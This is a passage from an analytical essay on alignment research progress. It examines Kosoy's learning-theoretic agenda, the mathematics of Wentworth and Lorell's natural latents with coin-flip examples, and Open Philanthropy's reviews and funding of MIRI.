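Kosoy returned to the report more than a year later, in a review for LessWrong's annual vote on the best posts of 2023. She listed new work, including Gergely Szűcs's article interpreting quantum mechanics through infra-Bayesian physicalism. She had mentored two other contributors in the MATS training programme. Hanna Gabor wrote up infra-Bayesian haggling, which did not exist in 2023 and which Kosoy now considered the most promising approach to interaction between agents. Ali Cataltepe worked out how to account for running time in string machines, one of Kosoy's candidate languages for hypotheses that a computer can handle.

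In that review she also announced two papers that have since appeared. One, with Appel as first author, is on robust online decision making. In its models, each decision leads to a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one, as in the bridge example. Appel and Kosoy extend a tool called the decision-estimation coefficient to this setting. Kosoy describes the tool as a nearly universal theory of regret bounds for episodic reinforcement learning. In the 2023 report she had asked only for an infra-Bayesian version of a narrower tool, and she later added a note there that they had done even better. This takes the theory well beyond bandits. But in episodic learning the agent regularly gets a fresh start, and Kosoy wrote in 2018 that learning without fresh starts is the most relevant kind for intelligence.

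The other paper deals with ambiguous online learning, in which a learner may give several answers at once, such as "rain or snow". The response counts as correct if one of the options turns out right and none was predictably wrong. Kosoy presented the paper as a preliminary result on her computational problem, which is to find a language rich enough to describe the real world but simple enough for a computer to plan with. Another paper linked to the agenda, on predicting sequences, appeared in April 2026.

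Other researchers had already worked on two of the items Kosoy listed as open in 2023. One of her proposed models was already known as a regular decision process, and Foster and colleagues had made significant progress on another question that she did not know about. She had warned of a high risk that she had missed known results in this part of the list, and she corrected both entries. These cases suggest that her problems matter to some learning theorists who may have no interest in alignment. They also show that the length of her list is a poor guide to how much remains unsolved.

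Kosoy needs more people to work on her open problems. Petillo introduced her in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, at the end of 2023, as an independent researcher supported by MIRI. She and Appel now form the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). She sought money for a third researcher in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an appeal on the funding site Manifund. The appeal raised nothing, but CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the preceding year, with money from the British research agency ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and a donor lottery.

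Donors can check much less in the appeal than in the status report. Kosoy's goals are to hire someone, train them, and produce new papers in three areas: how learners exploit the way the world is built from parts, agents that reason about their own computations, and interaction between agents. She names no theorem that the extra year should deliver. She writes only that the team has produced much relevant research, without pointing to the list of results in her own review. She is frank about the risks, including that the hire might not be skilled enough or that the chosen direction might largely fail.

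### No dates

Kosoy discusses pace most fully in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She was fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution to alignment, but found it "much harder to say" whether it would do so in time. She thought progress had been pretty good for the hours people had put in and that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole endeavour, but most of the work lay ahead. In her later review she repeated that there were more problems ready to work on than competent researchers, but did not estimate how long the work would take.

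She put no date on any of the problems. The only year that looks like a deadline is in the report's closing line, "See you all in 2028", which she footnoted "I hope...", and that can't be scored as a research forecast. So she has no missed deadlines like Wentworth's, but readers can't compare her expectations with what happened. Her claim about progress per hour is also hard to judge, because she reports neither the hours nor a rate that would have counted as bad.

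Kosoy describes an order of work that could serve as a rough scale of progress. The foundational theory comes first. The alignment protocol should then go from an informal model to a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, and then to one that people could conceivably build in a utopian scenario, such as a century with no other AI progress. In 2023 she placed the protocol at the informal stage.

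Kosoy said in 2023 that she would put considerable effort into recruiting. She has since mentored researchers, recorded lectures and published a reading list. A call for applicants to work with her went out in January 2026. Several of the new results came from people she had mentored. But she did not say how many researchers she hoped to recruit, and the appeal for a third member of CORAL suggests that the permanent team had stayed small.

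Other theorists also report progress partly by listing open problems, and some add forecasts, as Garrabrant did at MIRI in 2018. The survey of embedded agency he wrote with Demski lists open problems but gives no timetable. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, publishes a review of his year's work and his plans for the next year, a format closer to Wentworth's.

### What strangers can check

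The best argument for reporting by open problem is that it lets a reader who has never met the author find a mistake, as happened to Kosoy in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

One of Kosoy's research directions is a measure of how agent-like a policy is. A policy scores highly if it pursues some goal well under some set of beliefs, after a penalty for how complicated the goal and beliefs are. Without the penalty, every policy would score highly, because any behaviour is perfect for the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Kosoy hoped to use the measure to infer goals from behaviour, and conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two goals, the goals are essentially the same.

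A reader asked about changing a goal only in situations the policy never reaches. For example, if a Go program values some bizarre board position at −1.01 instead of −1, its winning strategy should stay the same. Kosoy replied that this was a good catch and that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". One can change a goal so that every outcome after an action the policy never takes is worthless, and the policy remains ideal. She suggested repairs, another reader proposed a counterexample to a related version, and she added a note to the original text.

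In another exchange, a reader claimed that a computable goal can still jump abruptly between nearly identical histories, and gave an example that depended on whether a certain symbol ever appears in an infinite sequence. Kosoy answered that a program has to stop after reading finitely many symbols, so it can't determine whether the symbol will appear later. The reader agreed. Both questions had answers that each side could recognize, which is rare in arguments about whether alignment research is going well.

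Readers also questioned whether Kosoy's definitions captured what she wanted. One argued that a powerful optimizer might score low as an agent because a short program can describe it. She called this an important point that she was well aware of, and said she expected this version of the measure to be only a toy model. A commenter welcomed the report as a sorely missing summary and linked to their own mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism, written to explain how much progress there had been on some of its questions.

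But few people can check any of this, and a donor who can't follow the proofs has to ask an expert. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* begins with eight textbooks on mathematics and theoretical computer science, from computational complexity to category theory, before it reaches AI. She admits she has not read every entry cover to cover.

### Whether solved problems bring alignment closer

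A reader can accept every proof and still doubt that the results make AI safer. One commenter liked the agenda but thought this style of work was overrated for reducing existential risk, compared with plans to have AI systems automate alignment research. Another asked who was thinking hard about what those automated researchers should do, and suggested they might work on Kosoy's problems.

Kosoy says people often ask her how a particular subproblem connects to alignment, and she answers that any fundamental question about intelligent agency is relevant. She argues that if an AI lacks some aspect of agency that nobody understands, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, unaligned AIs. If it has that aspect, nobody knows how or why, and it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and builders who leave something unaccounted for are likely to miss it.

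This is a good reason not to dismiss a subproblem for looking abstract. But both halves of the argument can fail. People might use a limited AI to help with safety without asking it to protect humanity by itself, and engineers often rely on things they only partly understand. The argument also gives little support for measuring progress by counting solved problems, because if every gap in understanding is likely to be fatal, an AI built after researchers have closed nine gaps out of ten is still probably unaligned.

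Marcus Ogren, Kosoy's spouse, defended the agenda in the comments on grounds that allow for partial success. He thought the main plan was good, but that the agenda could also help by exposing dangers nobody had noticed or supplying tools that other researchers use separately. He considered these benefits much smaller than a provably aligned AI but far more likely. One could check for these benefits by looking for alignment researchers outside the agenda who use its results.

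The agenda also depends on whether intelligence has a compact theory. Kosoy argued in 2018 that it does, citing the fact that humans evolved to cope with a prehistoric environment and later landed on the moon. She reasoned that a collection of tricks for surviving in one environment would hardly ever transfer so well, while a simple general method would. A commenter suggested a middle view, in which intelligence is a large number of innovations that each help somewhat across a fairly broad range of tasks, much as the human body has many useful features and no simple core. Kosoy found this plausible but expected only a few of the innovations to matter for the broad measures of performance she studies. If the commenter is closer to the truth, her list of problems could keep growing for a long time. Her plan already allows for some growth, as it calls for fairly good solutions to the five key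 problems and perhaps to others that will "crystallize in the process".

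## Whether the theorems on natural latents are the progress claimed

Wentworth has missed every dated target that has come due, but his mathematics may still be good. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, he and David Lorell call natural latents "a major foothold" on natural abstraction, and write that one could reasonably argue they are the only rigorous foothold to date. Outsiders can test this claim better than his estimates of his own productivity, because it rests on published theorems with short proofs.

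The theorems are part of a larger conjecture. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes most human concepts as summaries of the information about one chunk of the world that is relevant far away, and expects a wide range of minds to converge on roughly the same concepts. *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of his work by Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), separates the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that these abstractions depend on information that many parts of a system carry at once. A theorem can clarify what such information is like without showing that any actual mind identifies it.

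### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth named an early result, the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let $X_0$ be the original message and $X_t$ what player $t$ hears, and suppose each player hears only the one before. Then the players' information about the original can only shrink:

$$I(X_0;X_1)\ge I(X_0;X_2)\ge I(X_0;X_3)\ge\dots\ge 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. A quantity that only shrinks and can't fall below zero has to level off, so players far down the line lose almost no more information. According to the theorem, the summaries $f_t(X_t)=P(X_0\mid X_t)$, which contain everything player $t$ could infer about the original, converge to a limit as $t$ grows.

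Suppose the message has two bits, and each player copies the first perfectly but gets the second wrong one time in ten. The fifth player has the second bit wrong 34 per cent of the time and the twentieth 49 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing, so only the first bit survives. Wentworth concluded that all information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run". In a gas, the total energy behaves like the first bit and the velocity of a single molecule like the second.

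Chan, Lang and Jenner published the first full formal proof of the theorem about a year and a half after Wentworth's sketch. They confirmed the theorem but thought it much narrower than his description, because it covers only the limit of infinite distance. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise would drown out information about it long before it reached another galaxy. Most concepts people use are like the gear's speed, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

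### Mediation and redundancy

Natural latents do not need an infinite line. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent $\Lambda$ natural over two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given $\Lambda$, the two observations are independent, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they have in common.
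- Redundancy: an observer can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in a box. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine it, and someone who already knows it learns almost nothing about one chunk by examining another far away.

Real systems seldom meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. With two observations, the approximate conditions are

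$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}},\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\le\epsilon_{\text{red}}\ \text{ for } i=1,2$$

where $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing $X_i$.

A coin lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7, with both values equally likely at the start, and someone flips it in two batches of $n$, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The flips are independent given the bias $\Lambda$, so $P(x_1,x_2\mid\Lambda)=P(x_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\Lambda)$ and the mediation error is exactly zero for any $n$.

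Redundancy depends on the size of the batch. After a single head, an observer gives the higher bias a probability of 0.7, which leaves an uncertainty of

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7-0.3\log_2 0.3\approx 0.88\text{ bits}$$

out of the one bit the observer started with. In a longer batch, each head multiplies the odds of the higher bias by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so six heads in ten flips give odds of about 5.4 to 1. Averaging over every possible number of heads gives these figures:

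| Flips per batch | Redundancy error (bits) | Wrong guesses about the bias | Guarantee for a second agent (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 30% | 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.32 | about 10% | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.000063 | about 1 in 64,000 | 0.00013 |

With a hundred flips per batch, the bias is very nearly a natural latent. Two other candidates show why the definition needs both conditions. The number of heads in the first batch mediates perfectly, but it can't be determined from the second batch. A constant such as the number 5 is perfectly redundant, since it can be stated without looking at the flips, but it doesn't explain why the two batches tend to have similar proportions of heads.

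### What the theorem guarantees about two agents

The last column of the table comes from the main stability theorem. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same environment, perhaps with very different latents. The theorem assumes that:

1. They split the relevant part of the world into the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$.
2. They assign the same probability to every combination of values of $X_1$ and $X_2$.
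3. Within each agent's own model, that agent's latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If both are natural, each is a function of the other.

The proof is short. Bob's latent must account for everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. If Alice's latent is natural, each observation determines it, so the observations share it and Bob's latent must determine it too. For the converse, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because $X_1$ trivially accounts for everything it shares with $X_2$. He can also use $X_2$. Alice's guarantee must hold in both cases, so each observation alone must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

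With errors, the result becomes

$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$ are Alice's and Bob's latents, the mediation error is Bob's and the redundancy error is Alice's. If Alice uses the bias of the coin and Bob's latent mediates exactly, then with single flips the bound is 1.76 bits, which is useless because there was only one bit of uncertainty to begin with. With batches of a hundred, someone who knew Bob's latent would have at most 0.00013 bits of uncertainty left about Alice's.

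Wentworth and Lorell also consider a harder case, a coin whose bias may be any number between 0 and 1. A thousand flips can't determine the bias exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell use a coarser quantity, the median of a batch of flips, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. If there are two batches of a thousand flips, seeing one leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to one half. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

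The mathematics is solid. It gives an exact condition for a precisely stated kind of translation and explicit numbers for the errors. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use it to check whether a concept will carry over into a theory nobody has thought of yet, as Newtonian gravity carried over into general relativity.

However, the proof also shows that the theorem requires little of Bob. He meets every assumption even if he only stores the first batch of flips and never forms any notion of bias. Alice's concept is then a function of his latent only in the sense that somebody could calculate it from his records. An AI that kept raw camera footage could meet the assumptions in the same way, and finding a human concept in its memory might be as hard as finding it in the footage.

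Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition, but no proof, for why a system would represent natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. This claim matters most for alignment, because people who want to find natural latents among an AI's concepts need the AI to have formed them.

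### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it may break down if Alice and Bob make even slightly different predictions. This matters because a person and a far more capable AI would hardly ever make identical predictions. Wentworth raised a problem of this kind in 2024 in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, and in 2025 he confirmed that the theorems are not always robust to disagreement about the observations. He considers another version, based on short programs that reproduce the data, to be robust. A reader replied that both agents in that version still observe exactly the same data.

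Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some constraint ties the two observations together with certainty and they are otherwise independent. Some combinations of values must therefore be impossible. For example, if one chunk of a gas in equilibrium is at 10°C, a neighbouring chunk can't be at 20°C. A reader commenting on *Natural Latents: The Math*, the post that set out the theory, asked why these impossible combinations were necessary and agreed that they were after seeing the argument. The coin has no exact natural latent because any run of flips can follow any other, but it has a good approximate one because misleading pairs of long batches are extremely rare.

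One reviewer of that post called it an open question which environments contain many natural latents. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof on a related question. It claimed that wherever a looser, partly random kind of natural latent exists, a stricter kind, which the observations nearly determine, exists too. They later reported a fatal flaw in the proof, and the problem is open again. They deserve credit for correcting the announcement where readers would see it. But without the proof, it is unknown how many of the cases that first interested them contain the stricter kind, which the clean theorem needs.

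### The 2023 review and what later work repaired

Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the theory before most of these results existed. They thought natural abstraction was worth studying and found significant conceptual progress, but they did not accept Wentworth's statement that the core theory was "80% nailed down". Wentworth, who had seen a draft, answered their main criticisms point by point when the review came out.

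| Criticism in 2023 | Wentworth's reply | Position by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The results concern information and ignore how a mind encodes it | Agreed, and was working on it | Open |
| The definitions depend on how one divides a system into variables | The physical world supplies a division | The theorem assumes an agreed division |
| The theorems describe infinite limits | Agreed, and was working on it | Largely fixed by errors in bits |
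| No theorem shows that minds learn natural abstractions | Broadly agreed | Open |
| Many claims have only proof sketches | Formality should wait for the right definitions | Fixed for the main theorems |
| There are few experiments | Ran small ones for his own information | Still few |

The reviewers illustrated the criticism about encoding with a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A scrambled message contains all the information in the original, so the two are equivalent by measures such as mutual information, but nobody can read the scrambled one. The same objection applies to the 2025 theorem, because "a function of Bob's latent" includes functions that no computer could evaluate in a practical amount of time.

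Wentworth disagreed with the reviewers' objection about the choice of variables. The reviewers imagined two particles that are always either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Each particle's position reveals the shared sign. If the system is instead described by the centre of mass and the distance between the particles, only the centre of mass reveals the sign, so the redundancy disappears although nothing physical has changed. Wentworth answered that influences in our universe are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide it into variables, and that it makes no sense to combine the states of distant patches of space into one variable. One of the reviewers replied that physicists reasonably describe large collections of particles by their centre of mass.

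A physicist gave Wentworth some support in the comments, saying that researchers defining the branches of a quantum wavefunction had met a similar problem and were using spatial locality to solve it. Locality probably does rule out the strangest divisions, but it doesn't settle how large the pieces should be, and the coin example shows that their size can determine whether there is a guarantee. If someone flips the coin two hundred times, Alice gets an almost perfect guarantee about its bias when the flips are grouped into two batches of a hundred. She gets none when they are treated as two hundred separate observations, because each flip leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into larger chunks for this reason.

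The reviewers were also right that Wentworth had oversold some results. He had called it "basically proven" that the information relevant far away usually fits into a summary much smaller than the system, but his theorems did not address the size of the summary. He conceded that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much.

His informality also caused problems. In one post he wrote that he would ignore certain subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". In his replies he argued that academics often formalize too early to make their work easy to defend, and that he wanted to find the right pieces quickly. But a proof he had mentioned in his 2022 update turned out to be wrong. Writing out the details is the usual way to catch such errors before announcing a result. He told the reviewers about the error himself, and put the chance that the statement was false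 at 80 per cent. The error may be another reason why his next yearly post didn't mention the planned paper.

By this list, Wentworth and Lorell made real progress in the two and a half years after the review. They replaced infinite limits with finite errors, which Wentworth admitted was harder than he had expected, and published complete proofs of the main theorems. The gaps about encoding and about what minds actually learn are still open, and these were the gaps that kept the mathematics from serving its purpose. One of the reviewers later stood by the critique and wrote that Wentworth's writing had been "wildly more optimistic" than the reviewer's own view.

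Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on the same review, thought the theory needed a stronger connection to learning theory. If all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, researchers should ask which abstractions a learner can acquire with limited data and computing power. She suspected that Wentworth's diagrams of dependent variables were close to, but not quite, the language in which efficient learners represent the world.

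### What the authors say remains unexplained

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in their 2025 update to *The Plan* that their theory is unfinished. They still lack an account of how to represent natural latents, what laws connect high-level variables, and how to get from a high-level description back to realistic low-level detail. To fill in a small region of a system, they would first need a realistic state for the region's boundary, and they don't know how to produce one.

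One commenter suggested that most technical diagrams consist of parts joined by lines because of human limitations, not because nature favours that form. Methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C because of a vast number of interactions between molecules. Nobody draws a diagram of those interactions because nobody could follow it, so textbooks explain the simulation program instead. If the commenter is right, studying human diagrams will reveal which parts of nature suit human minds, and a more capable AI may not be limited to those parts.

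Wentworth and Lorell also do not know how a neural network stores the structure of its environment. They think singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings, or something like it, is probably a necessary tool. A commenter objected that the basic version of this theory describes an ideal learner that tries every possible setting, while real training moves in small steps from the network's current settings. Small steps will practically never find a solution with a thousand parts that do nothing until all are in place. If a network can learn the solution in chunks of up to fifty parts, each useful by itself, the largest chunk determines most of the training time. On this view, two networks in the same environment might learn different things because they took different routes.

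### Whether concepts are too varied for one theory

The harshest comments under the 2025 update concerned the whole approach. The reader who had questioned Wentworth's pace also thought Wentworth had moved straight from a few examples to a very general theory, a mistake that Francis Bacon attributed to the followers of Aristotle. The reader thought this had probably made the theory "overly simplistic and probably basically useless". To the reader, it seemed to lump together things that anyone who studies language separates from the start, such as a particular tree and the category of trees.

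A second reader agreed and saw only a slightly better understanding of "some extremely toy cases". This reader compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, and guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to our understanding of concepts. The first reader thought that figure was much too high and, despite the criticism, ranked Wentworth's philosophical writing about alignment third, behind Yudkowsky's and Douglas Hofstadter's. The second reader later said the number might be nearer 1,000, and put Wentworth in the top ten for publicly displayed understanding of alignment.

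Nobody can check a count like that, but particular concepts are useful tests. In 2023 a reader asked how redundancy could account for the number three, which is about as natural as a concept can be. The reader had a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor, and none of them alone reveals that there are three things.

The theory did better on another test case. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Math* pointed out that women may be nicer than men on average, but that nobody could discover this by meeting one woman and one man. The answer was that the latent is the average over a large group. Dropping any one person hardly changes that average, so it satisfies an earlier and weaker redundancy condition. Satisfying the stronger condition of the 2025 paper would require comparing two large groups, as with the two batches of flips. The theory can therefore handle some statistical concepts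 that at first seem to be counterexamples, as long as someone chooses the right groups.

Neither Wentworth nor Lorell appears to have answered these objections under the update. They already concede part of the case in their list of gaps, since a theory with no account of laws or representation leaves out much of what people mean by a concept. They could also say that physicists made progress by starting with simple systems such as gases. That is a good defence of the method, and it supports calling natural latents a first piece, but it does not support an estimate that most of the core theory is done.

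Other researchers might also dispute that this is the only rigorous foothold. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in the Shallow Review survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the topic. It lists other mathematical work alongside natural latents, including condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, and factored space models by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. Wentworth and Lorell hedged the claim, and whether it holds depends on what one considers the core problem. "A major foothold" is the safer description, and the stability theorem justifies it for the narrow problem of when one agent's latent must be recoverable from another's.

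### What a decisive test would look like

An experiment could show whether real systems and trained networks come close enough to the theorem's conditions for it to explain anything, though it couldn't refute the theorem itself. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. In 2025 a reader asked Wentworth and Lorell whether they had tried to implement the translation between agents that the proof describes, but got no answer. The nearest attempt was the failed image editor, which took too many shortcuts to be strong evidence either way.

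There is some evidence that networks converge on similar representations. Wentworth and Lorell cite the success of merging separately trained networks, and 2024 work by Huh and colleagues on representations that different networks share. But when Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on a small algebra task in 2023, the networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and data order. None of this bears directly on natural latents, because nobody worked out beforehand which shared concepts the theory predicts. Networks could also resemble each other only because engineers train them in similar ways on similar data.

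A better test would begin with the environment. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a method that limits how much worse the latent it finds can be than the best one possible, so if it finds no good natural latent, researchers can rule out a much better one. They could therefore sort a range of physical systems into those with good natural latents and those without, and publish the list before training anything. They would then train networks of several designs on images or video of those systems, and look for each predicted latent with a very simple decoder. The decoder has to be simple because the theorem already implies that an elaborate one could recover the latent from raw footage. Wentworth would probably reject a test on language models, since he thinks that people who apply this work directly to them are deeply confused.

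If the networks converged on the predicted latents in a form the simple decoder could read, and converged much less on everything else, even sceptics would have reason to accept that the theory explains why minds share concepts. If they converged just as strongly in systems with no good natural latent, something else would be causing the convergence. If most ordinary systems turned out to have no good natural latent, the theorem would still be true but would apply to little beyond gases and coins.

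## Whether outside reviewers saw the same progress at MIRI

MIRI's theorems went through a more formal review than Wentworth's. In 2016, Open Philanthropy examined five of MIRI's results while deciding how much money to give it, and judged progress on agent foundations to be limited. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, an area in which MIRI gave itself its top grade for both 2015 and 2016.

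Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what extra employees would contribute. Two of its four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written works. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, had not been written up, and MIRI wanted it kept confidential. MIRI presented it to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, who were the only people to review it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

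The external reviewers had to say whether the arguments were sound, how new and how difficult the results were, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoners that can't work out everything their knowledge implies. The advisers had to say how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, and whether more like them would reduce the risk from AI. Before any reviews came in, the foundation's Nick Beckstead asked Nate Soares to predict the verdicts. Soares gave percentages for "bad", "meh" and "good":

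| Subject of the work | Forecast for external reviewers (bad / meh / good) | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem provers that reason about their own logic | 25 / 65 / 10 | An important milestone |
| Probabilities that respect logical relationships | 20 / 60 / 20 | Clear enough, but neither reviewer was much impressed |
| Learning when answers arrive late | 35 / 57 / 8 | Adds little, with gaps in the proofs |
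| Vanessa Kosoy's draft on optimal predictors | 40 / 35 / 25 | Reviews unpublished, but "very mixed" overall |

### What the reviewers made of the papers

The best-received paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, deals with a program that has to check a new version of itself before installing it. Gödel proved that a sufficiently powerful logic can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply approve a successor that uses the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar let each version assume slightly more than the next. A program with strong enough assumptions for $n$ rounds of checking can approve a successor that has enough for $n-1$. They built this into an existing theorem prover. The external reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background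 to start such a project immediately.

The paper on late answers got the worst reviews. It models a learner that predicts the results of longer and longer computations by choosing which experts to trust. If the answer to question $n$ arrives $e^n$ steps late, the learner has seen only six answers by step 1,000, so it may never find out which expert is best. Scott Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor therefore assumed that one expert already makes the best possible predictions, and proved that their algorithm eventually matches it. One external reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another estimated that a postdoc would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof.

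Open Philanthropy described the work as nontrivial but unimpressive, with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as a notable exception. It compared all the work reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial to reducing AI risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

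### What MIRI thought the papers were for

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that neither of the two published papers on logical uncertainty was particularly compelling alone. MIRI found them interesting because their methods seemed incompatible. He had counted the pair as one result in MIRI's list, but Open Philanthropy had them reviewed separately.

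Some objections came from judging the papers as ordinary computer science. An external reviewer complained that one algorithm needed doubly exponential time. A computation that takes $2^{2^n}$ steps needs about 18 billion billion of them when $n$ is only 6. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for a practical algorithm. The existing ideal theories of learning could not be computed at all, so he counted a computable method as progress.

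At least one reviewer seems to have missed part of the argument. The reviewer asked why the paper on late answers ignored the simplest standard method, which gives each expert a weight based on past success. Soares pointed to an example in the paper designed to make that method fail, in which one coin flip settles a long run of questions. After a single lucky flip, an expert who always predicts heads can seem to have been right many times, and the standard method gives that expert far too much weight.

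The advisers' objections were more fundamental. One wanted to see research like double Q-learning. Q-learning, a way of training AI systems by reward, tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Double Q-learning corrects for this, and it also improved performance in modern systems. Soares thought this was good work, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI. He traced most of the disagreement to two other questions, neither of which a reviewer can settle by checking a proof: how hard it is to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can influence which kind of advanced AI people build first.

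Before the reviews began, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued against judging research by its difficulty. In an email that Soares appended to his reply, he predicted that techniques usable in a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He regarded a hard-looking proof as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". By that standard, the reviewers gave their highest praise to the wrong kind of paper. Yudkowsky may be right that useful ideas look simple, but trivial ideas can look simple too, and he gave the reviewers no way to tell them apart.

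### Why the foundation gave more money

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, and decided against it mainly because of the reviews. It still wanted to give something because it was unsure of its own assessment, thought few people were qualified to make one, and valued MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, also tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

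When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it told donors that the reviews were "generally negative". It said it was more confident than the reviewers that the two criticised papers on logical uncertainty were steps in the right direction, because they had led directly to logical induction.

Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in two years and to ask for a stronger case that was easier to evaluate, but it acted sooner. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. The foundation had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

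Logical induction, which uses a market that no trader can exploit, met two requirements that had seemed incompatible. A reviewer who had considered the earlier results two easy answers to oddly chosen questions could now see why someone would ask both questions.

One favourable review can also outweigh several unfavourable ones. By Bayes' rule, a verdict changes the odds that MIRI has made real progress by this factor:

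$$\frac{P(\text{verdict}\mid\text{progress})}{P(\text{verdict}\mid\text{no progress})}$$

MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of reviewers are unimpressed if the progress is real and 95 per cent if it isn't. An unfavourable review then multiplies the odds that the progress is real by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, while a favourable one multiplies them by 0.20/0.05, or 4. About eight independent unfavourable reviews would cancel one favourable review. Real reviewers share training and tastes, so their verdicts aren't independent, and anyone who keeps looking for a favourable reviewer will probably find one eventually.

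After the new review, most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research. But it now had a stronger case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. The larger grant is therefore evidence that the foundation thought funding MIRI was a better bet than before, but much weaker evidence that it now agreed with MIRI about its progress.

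In 2017, Dewey published his personal view that this research, if brought to maturity, had about a 10 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, given the other approaches available. He still wanted somebody to fund it at roughly its existing scale, because few others would do the work and it might matter.

### What outsiders could judge after 2017

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in February 2019, three months after MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had in its earlier write-ups. If MIRI spent both grants evenly, together they provided nearly $2.6 million a year, more than five times the 2016 grant.

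MIRI's largest research effort was mostly private, and outsiders could only partly make up for that by talking to its staff. In November 2019, MIRI researcher Buck Shlegeris invited the public to ask him anything in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He promised candid answers that nobody else at MIRI would vet, but he couldn't answer many of the questions because the work wasn't public.

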